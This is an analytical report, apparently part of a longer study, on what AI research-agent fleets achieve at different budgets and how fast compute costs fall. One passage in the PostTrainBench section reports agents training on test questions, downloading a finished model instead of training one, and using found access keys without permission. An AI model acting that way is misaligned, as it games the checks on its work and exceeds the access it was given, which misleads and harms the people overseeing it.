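The most striking result from a large group of agents is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

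OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents had already spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

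OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The group that found the proof received this help. These steps reduced duplication, but OpenAI's staff organised some of them, so the agents did not coordinate entirely by themselves. During the work, OpenAI switched to a version of the model with further training.

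The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second and sent three messages an hour. At GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday-equivalent, their combined output was about 4,400 to 44,000 workday-equivalents a day, roughly that of a medium fleet. Forty-one of the racks in the earlier Kimi K2.6 example could produce tokens at the same rate with long inputs, though OpenAI's model may need far more compute per token.

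OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

The result shows that 10,000 agents can work together on a hard problem, but not how much the last 9,000 contributed. OpenAI has not tried the problem with one agent, and one success cannot show how performance changes with the number of agents. Brown attributes less than 10% of the success to the multi-agent system and most of it to the strength of the model.

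The agents also built on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the proof, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of the progress he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before it was public.

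The Euler result is more encouraging for a small fleet because it took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At the speed of the Navier–Stokes agents, 100 agents would deliver 44 to 440 workday-equivalents a day, which is about the output of a small fleet. But the agents used a model that nobody outside OpenAI could download.

### From proofs to AI research

Mathematics is unusually well suited to a swarm of agents, because thousands can fail as long as one succeeds and the others can recognise the success. In this case, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In AI research, by contrast, checking an idea often takes repeated training runs.

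Brown draws a similar distinction in 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*. Thinking is almost the only limit in mathematics, while machine learning also needs experiments, some of which must run in sequence. Brown therefore does not expect AI research to become 100 times as fast overnight. Brown would consider even a threefold speedup enormous, but thinks either 50% or tenfold is possible. Many machine learning problems do have a numerical measure of success, which is an advantage over more open-ended research.

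Agents should still be able to divide up the reading, write code in parallel and review each other's reasoning. *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026) reports Brown's example of two agents that reached different answers, compared their reasoning and agreed on which was right. Such a discussion can settle a question in mathematics, but agents that disagree about whether a training method will work in a larger model may have to wait for an experiment.

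Trammell proposes measuring the limits directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. This would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. It would also distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

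### How much the limits help a small fleet

At λ = 0.5, a fleet with 10,000 times as many copies as another has only 100 times the effective effort. If researchers together can use at most 10,000 workday-equivalents a day, the advantage falls to ten times. A developer with a tenth of a leading laboratory's copies has about 32% of the laboratory's effective effort at λ = 0.5 and 20% at λ = 0.7.

These figures probably understate the advantage of a leading laboratory. Extra copies add the least when they all work on one problem, and a laboratory can spread them over many separate projects. It can also use surplus chips to make copies think faster or longer, or to run more experiments, which a small fleet may not have enough chips to do. A small fleet with an equally good model therefore has its best chance of keeping up on a few well-chosen problems that need little experiment compute. Across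 AI research as a whole, a large fleet could do tens or hundreds of times as much work as a small one.

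## What research agents have achieved on small and large budgets

A fleet of research agents can speed up its owner's work without discovering anything new, and its discoveries may not improve the best AI models. Published results often show only one of these effects. Several projects costing $100,000 or less have produced new findings, but the evidence on whether AI has made the best models improve faster comes from laboratories with very large budgets.

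### Anthropic's pace of progress

The most detailed outside study of a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half METR employees worked full time at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

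METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

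METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by themselves, although researchers saw "signs of life". The speedup therefore came from people working with agents.

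Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details about bottlenecks are redacted. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so the public cannot tell how much compute the faster progress took.

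The introduction of reasoning models is a rival explanation for the AECI trend. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that change. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

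Consistent with this, METR finds that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests two other reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Model size may also matter. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that the scores of public models alone could fit a jump with no later acceleration, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but we cannot tell from the public data whether AI caused most of it.

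### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would now be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
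2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If both matter equally and ρ, the measure of how easily one replaces the other, is 0, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic employees informally estimate the increase at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But employees often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's figure assumes that ρ is 0. In the formula for labour and experiment compute, ten times the labour gives 2.4 times the output at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times at ρ = 0. Both results are compatible with METR's estimate, so Anthropic's experience does little to narrow the range for ρ.

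Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speedup from labour, with no faster growth in compute, rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists expect. Davidson still thinks that a shortage of compute could slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in models larger than any yet trained, and researchers could not find these without more training compute.

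Anthropic's result is a poor guide to what a developer with little compute could achieve. Anthropic kept adding training compute at its usual rate, while a small developer may have to work with the same chips for years. A tenfold increase in effective labour would also require much more than a tenfold increase in the number of researchers. At λ = 0.5, it would take 100 times as many. Cotra compares a tenfold increase in effective labour to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

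Estimates based on code are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. From a similar figure, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

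John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller AI company Thinking Machines, says in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that a model does not make its user 100 times as productive, even though it may write far more code than a person. He says the model's poor judgement and inability to check its own work hold the research back.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

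In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much inference its own staff use. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of researchers by usage were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them more hesitantly.

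Many organisations could afford the median researcher's agents. Eight GPUs at $5 an hour each cost $960 a day, and a group of 20 could match the median spending per researcher for $3 million a year. They would find it much harder to match the experiments those agents start.

OpenAI also found that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. It stresses that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in research output, since an agent-hour may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's time.

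The average researcher thus has about one agent running around the clock. Even if OpenAI had several thousand researchers, it would be running only several thousand agents at a time, compared with the 300,000 copies that Dean forecast for the leading company in early 2027. OpenAI's figures leave out some agent use, but probably not enough to account for the difference. A leading laboratory may so far have accelerated its research with far fewer agents than its chips could run.

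The agents still depend on people. OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning, so an organisation without experienced researchers would probably gain less from them.

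### Post-training on a small budget

Small-budget experiments often use post-training because a base model, which can only continue text, is free to download and quick to improve. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one H100 to turn a base model into a useful assistant. At $2 an hour, the chip time costs about $20, not including the agent's tokens. The benchmark uses four open base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and scores the results on mathematics, science, coding, software tool use, creative writing and health advice.

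The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official post-trained versions. Agents did better when they could focus on one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of using software tools, higher than the official version's score.

The official models are a demanding baseline because their developers had far more time and compute. A fairer comparison would give a person the same GPU for the same ten hours. The agents' scores also need checking, because some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. A small group would have to catch this behaviour itself, and the $20 does not include the staff time needed to do so.

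Counting GPUs can also understate the compute a project uses. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents have 12 hours to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on one H100 or a 35-billion-parameter model on eight H20s, a slower Nvidia chip. They can also call larger open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, at up to two million tokens a minute, or 1.44 billion over the 12 hours. Other companies process those tokens on their chips.

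An agent needs a fairly capable model to do this work at all. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model small enough for one large GPU, performed poorly as an agent for autonomous training. A group that can run only such a model may have enough compute for the experiments but no agent able to conduct them.

*RSI Arena* (2026) tested larger open models alongside closed ones. It gave each of ten agents a limited token credit and up to 1,000 GPU-hours, worth about $2,000 at $2 an hour. GPT-6 Astra spent $288 on tokens, nearly all of its credit. In the first stage, only ten of the agents' 120 main benchmark scores were higher than those of NVIDIA's own post-trained version of the model. Four of the ten were on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and four were on scientific coding.

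Agents that used more compute did not produce better models. Across the ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours and people's ratings of the models was −0.21, and the correlation with benchmark progress was −0.01. The open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 all used more than 90% of their allotted GPU-hours. Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, yet people rated the model it trained above the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used about 1,000.

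Ten agents are too few for a reliable correlation, and each chose how much compute to use, so any of them might have done better with more. But one agent used fifty times as much compute as another, and this did not make up for using it less well. The result agrees with TasteVal's finding that better models need less experiment compute. A group relying on a weaker open model may therefore waste much of the little compute it has.

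### Improving training code

Other agents have improved the code that trains a small model from scratch. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), they worked on NanoChat-D12, a 12-layer language model that had to finish training within 90 minutes. They raised its score on a set of language tests from 0.1618 with the human-written code to 0.2244, an improvement of 39%.

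The original model mixed attention layers that look only at nearby text with layers that look further back. The agents kept only the longer-range kind, because it ran faster on their GPUs, and used the time saved to train the model on more text. They also added a small adjustment that lets the model learn how likely each token is in general.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a similar small model and wrote down 31 lessons. One of them is the opposite finding, that four short-range layers for every long-range layer worked better than three. Both findings can be correct, because the projects used different set-ups and time limits, but a developer could not safely apply either to a large model without retesting it.

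The agent's first lesson was that more training steps beat a larger model "for this compute budget". Its best model had 80.9 million parameters and trained on about 360 million tokens, which takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Moonshot used more than 30 million times as many operations to train Kimi K2.5, so the lesson would need testing at several intermediate scales.

*AutoScientists* (2026) used five-minute training runs. At that length, one GPU can finish 50 experiments in just over four hours, so a team of agents can try many ideas with little compute. According to the paper, five minutes is too short to train the model fully, and the score used in the experiments does not measure performance on language tasks. Short runs favour changes that speed up early learning, which may not be the changes that produce the best model after months of training.

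Some improvements to small models also work on large ones. People developed Muon, a method for updating weights, while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a cheap contest. Both of the tuned models already used Muon, and Moonshot, a leading developer, later used a version of it to train Kimi K2. Moonshot first had to adapt the method and test it at a much larger size.

### From small models to commercial ones

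Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest test of whether agents' findings carry over. The copies looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people may have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

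Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Assuming eight-hour days and METR's rate of $150 an hour, the two researchers' time would be worth $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for a similar sum.

Anthropic used two small open models for this, a strong one with 4 billion parameters and a weak one with 0.5 billion. The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when the company tried the method on a commercial model. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* puts the improvement on a commercial version of Claude Sonnet at 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

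A later experiment went better because the agent worked on the large model from the start. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix safety failures in a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

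This is encouraging for owners of open weights because the agent improved a model more capable than itself with only 2,000 training examples. A group with a downloaded model such as Kimi K3 could try similar experiments without paying to train a large model from scratch. But training and testing that 2.8-trillion-parameter model dozens of times would take more than the eight B300s needed to run it. Anthropic's agent also only came close to a result the company already had, so it saved effort but did not make Claude Opus 4.8 safer than the released version.

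Patel asked three researchers at smaller companies why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, replied that AI might become extremely good at every task people can benchmark but do less well on other tasks. Millidge considers this unlikely, because training on specific tasks already improves models more broadly. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thinks the answer may depend on how far today's methods are from the best possible ones, rather than on how many copies of a model a company can run.

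### Research that needs few experiments

In some fields, a modest budget is enough to produce a finding with immediate consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The model found it in 60 hours, with about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

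At $5 per GPU-hour, $100,000 would rent eight B300s for about three and a half months. Cryptography suits a small budget because researchers can check an attack by reasoning and ordinary computation, without training models. Cost is also an incomplete measure of access, since the tokens for HAWK cost a modest amount but the model was closed.

Tim Dettmers, who runs a university research group, expects small budgets to become an advantage. His *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) describes PhD students who believe research outside the leading laboratories has become meaningless because universities have so few GPUs. He argues that agents have changed this by reducing a year of engineering and experiments to weeks or days. In his view, once a single project is easy, the hard part is building a set of tools that work together, and universities have the freedom to do this and give the results away.

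The group's own software is meant to show that large models no longer need large machines. It runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a Mac at 450 tokens a second, using 1.5 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. Dettmers says a computer with 128 GB of memory can run the 550-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4.1. At 1.5 bits per parameter, the weights would take about 103 GB and so would fit, but Dettmers gives no figures for how much ability a model loses when compressed this much.

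Dettmers also tested whether an agent could choose its own research. The agent had to find a bioinformatics problem with recent publications, fast progress and an evaluation that the group's hardware could handle. In about two hours on a machine in the laboratory, it tested the best published heuristic method (one that uses approximate rules), set a new lower bound for such methods and came closer to methods that use trained models and need more compute, but it did not match the best overall result. It also found errors in the data that researchers use to evaluate this problem.

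Two hours of work on one machine is a striking demonstration, and finding errors in shared data is useful to everyone in a field. But the agent picked a problem that needed little compute, so its success isn't evidence that compute no longer matters for problems that need more. Dettmers was also promoting the group's software and had not yet released all of it. The stronger argument is that many worthwhile problems take little compute to test, and agents let a few people work on far more of them.

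### Speed, discovery and better models

The table sorts the main results by cost, using $2 per GPU-hour for the first two rows.

| Project | Compute and cost | Result | Comparison | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench* | 10 GPU-hours, about $20, plus tokens | 23.2% average | 51.1% for official models | Automation of routine work |
| *RSI Arena* | Up to 1,000 GPU-hours, about $2,000, plus tokens | 10 of 120 scores beat the official model | NVIDIA's official model | Automation of routine work |
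| Anthropic's nine copies | About $18,000 | 0.97 of the gap recovered | 0.23 for two people in seven days | A new finding about small models |
| HAWK attack | About $100,000 | Key strength halved | Two years of expert review | A new finding of practical use |
| Anthropic as a whole | A leading laboratory's budget | About twice the earlier pace | Its own pace up to October 2025 | Faster improvement of leading models |

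Faster work is the easiest benefit to get from an agent on a small budget, because people can give it the tasks it does well and correct it when it fails. A small group that has been short of engineers may gain more per person than a large laboratory.

Agents can also produce new findings on small budgets, at least where the findings are inexpensive to check. The weak-to-strong result came from a model released in February 2026. Given how far open models trail closed ones, a group could probably now attempt the same work with downloaded weights. Harder findings can cost much more, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did.

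None of these small-budget projects has improved on the best existing models. The direct evidence of faster progress at the frontier comes from Anthropic, which had strong unreleased models, experienced researchers and the compute to test their ideas at full scale. METR could not say publicly how much each of these contributed, so Anthropic's speedup does not prove that the compute was essential. But an improvement to small models reaches the frontier only when someone uses it to train a leading model. A group that cannot afford that training can publish its method, as Muon's creators did, and the largest developers can then use it to build better models.

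## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The cost of getting the same work from an AI system falls every year, so a given research budget soon buys more. By one estimate, this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a fleet of AI systems that only a few companies can afford now would cost a few million dollars a year within two years. The leading laboratories' fleets would become cheaper just as quickly.

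### Tokens, operations and prices

The cost of a capability level is the lowest cost at which any available model can do a task to a fixed standard, such as answering 75% of the questions in an exam correctly. It is the product of three quantities:

cost per task = tokens per task × operations per token × price per operation

Tokens per task fall when a model needs less reasoning or fewer attempts. Operations per token fall when a smaller model, or one with fewer active parameters, becomes good enough for the task. The price per operation falls when chips improve, when operators use them more fully or when providers accept lower profits. If a new model needs half as many tokens and a third as many operations per token, and each operation costs two-thirds as much, the task costs 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/9 as much as before.

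Improvements in chips account for a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the arithmetic speed a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, which lowers the price per operation by about a third a year. If the total fall is 13-fold a year, the other causes together account for a factor of 13/1.49, or about 8.7.

One of these causes is that chips now do more work at a given arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, probably in part because memory got faster.

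### Epoch AI's estimate

The 13-fold figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report that uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score and date, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach that score, comparing models, reasoning settings and token limits. The cost of reaching a score fell by about 47% a quarter, so after a year it was about a thirteenth of its starting level (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

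*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell about 725-fold, and better chips would account for less than a twofold fall.

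The cost in the example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Costs fall fastest just after a score is first reached, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the subject. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

Other estimates of this kind vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and 3.2-fold on another, AIME 2024. An August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, calculates from Artificial Analysis's cost per task that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

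### A billion-dollar fleet

An actor spending $1 billion a year on running AI researchers could rent about 320 racks of 72 GPUs at $5 per GPU-hour. On well-specified software work, these racks would deliver roughly 34,000 to 340,000 workday-equivalents a day, which is between the output of a medium fleet and that of a large one.

If the cost falls 13-fold a year, work that costs $1 billion at the start costs about $77 million after one year and about $6 million after two. Renting two of the racks cost about $6 million at the start. A university department with a large grant could then afford a fleet that most companies could not have afforded two years earlier.

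This calculation applies a rate measured on short questions to research tasks that may take an agent hours or days. There are several reasons to expect costs to fall more slowly for research.

Small differences in error rate matter more in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and a cheaper one 99% of the time. They are hard to tell apart on a single question, but if a task has 200 steps and any error ruins it, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Agents can often correct their mistakes, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, a cheap model that matches an older one on exam questions may be unable to replace it in research.

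Developers can also train small models to do well on a known type of test. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) checked nine of the benchmarks used to compare older and newer models. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices from 59% to 32%.

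Another problem is that Epoch AI measures what customers pay. Roodman and Bye suggest that costs fall fastest at first because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own chips never paid that premium, so it saves nothing when the premium disappears. The cheapest model in the GPQA example is also closed, so operators that rely on open weights get the same saving only when someone releases an equally efficient open-weight model.

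On the other hand, the ability of models to do research is new, so its cost may now be falling at its fastest. Nobody has yet tracked the cost of a fixed AI research task for long enough to find out.

### A slower rate for research

The price of tokens from models of a given ability may be the best available substitute. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. With capability, speed and other features held constant, the price per token fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026. Programming makes up half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, so the data are closer to research work than exam questions are.

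Zhu estimates an even slower fall of 40% per year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a wide 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. It gives every model on sale the same weight, including the many that cost more than others of similar ability, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest option.

These two studies do not account for changes in the number of tokens used per task. If newer models need fewer tokens for the same research, its cost falls faster than the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it rose or fell. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

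The table applies each rate to the same billion-dollar fleet.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | 30-fold | $33 million | $1.1 million | 1.4 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $77 million | $5.9 million | 1.8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $100–200 million | $10–40 million | 2.0–2.9 |
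| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4-fold | $290 million | $84 million | 3.7 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | $600 million | $360 million | 9.0 |

For long research tasks, 3.4-fold is a more cautious planning figure than Epoch AI's 13-fold. At the slower rate, the fleet would still cost $84 million after two years, 14 times as much as at Epoch AI's rate. A large company or a state could pay that, but few universities could.

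The cost of experiments may fall more slowly than the cost of running the AI researchers that propose them. Suppose the actor spends another $1 billion a year on experiments, and their cost falls only as fast as chips improve. After two years at Epoch AI's rate, running the researchers would cost $6 million, but the experiments would cost $450 million. Better training methods could make the experiments cheaper, unless the experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

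### GPU rental prices in 2026

Chip performance per dollar has improved for buyers, but renting a given chip became more expensive during 2026. In June, the Chinese financial news report *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (中财网, 2026) cited an analysts' note that put the price of renting a B200 at $5.10 an hour, up from $2.63. One-year contracts for the older H100 had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. All capacity for rent without a contract had sold out, and a buyer of 1,000 GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months for delivery.

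Rental prices normally fall as a chip ages, but the H100, released in 2022, became more expensive. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, 22% more than a month earlier, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The median advertised price was 29% higher, at $3.53, so cost estimates depend on which measure is used.

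The most recent weekly rental prices for newer chips are higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on 28 November. At these prices, the eight B300s needed to run Kimi K3 cost $87 an hour, compared with $40 at the $5 rate in the earlier examples, and $1 billion would rent about 170 racks' worth of B200s instead of 320.

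These prices come from different trackers, so comparing June's figure with November's would exaggerate the rise. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (4 December) gives figures from a single tracker, Silicon Data. Between May and November, B200 prices rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. The smaller rises for longer contracts suggest that the market expects the shortage to ease.

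It may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers at about the same time. As of the start of December, renting a recent GPU clearly costs more than it did in spring, but it is unclear whether prices are still rising.

A rise of 28% in six months would be 64% over a year. If the rise lasted that long and everything except the price per operation kept improving at the same rate, the cost of the billion-dollar fleet would fall less. At Epoch AI's rate, it would be about $190 million after a year instead of $77 million. At the slower rate, it would be about $710 million instead of $290 million. More expensive chips therefore matter most if the models themselves improve slowly. An actor that already owns its chips avoids the higher rent, although it gives up the money it could earn by renting them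 out.

### Demand for tokens and capacity to produce them

Rents could rise further if demand keeps outgrowing supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If demand and capacity were equal today and both trends continued, capacity would meet about a third of demand after one year and a ninth after two.

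The capacity estimate is more reliable than the demand estimate because it is based on chip sales. It also agrees with Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a dataset in which total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The demand estimate is based mainly on how many tokens Google and other providers process. A tenfold rise in tokens does not require ten times the compute if many of the new tokens come from small models. Token use also grew partly because tokens became cheaper, so its growth might slow if prices rose.

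Sales on OpenRouter grew even faster, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. OpenRouter is a single marketplace that started from a very low level, so its growth is weak evidence of the size of the worldwide shortage. More recent supply figures are slightly better than those from May. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents is faster than 3.4-fold, but still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

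Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that have become good enough. Research agents would be among the worst affected, because they tend to need the most capable models and long contexts. Epoch AI estimates that software engineers alone could demand 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, while Nvidia's recent chips could produce 500 million with long inputs. A small research operator would also have to compete for that capacity with leading laboratories, which can usually pay more.

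The cost of a fixed capability can keep falling during such a shortage. A task that needs a large model this year may need only a small one next year, and the saving can exceed the rise in compute rental prices. The price of using the best available model could rise over the same period.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set amount of research at a set level of ability, such as everything the billion-dollar fleet can do today. The time until another actor can afford it depends on the actor's budget and on how fast the cost falls:

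years = ln(current cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

For a budget of $10 million a year, this gives 1.8 years at a 13-fold fall and 3.7 years at a 3.4-fold fall, as in the table. If the cost keeps falling steadily, every actor with a constant budget eventually crosses the threshold. For example, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, on general benchmarks, the best open models that could run on a single consumer GPU were at most about a year behind the best models of any kind.

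A moving threshold is set by what the leading laboratories can do at the time. If c is the cost of one workday-equivalent, an actor with budget B can buy B/c of them. For a leader and a follower who pay the same price, the ratio of their fleets is:

(B_leader ÷ c) ÷ (B_follower ÷ c) = B_leader ÷ B_follower

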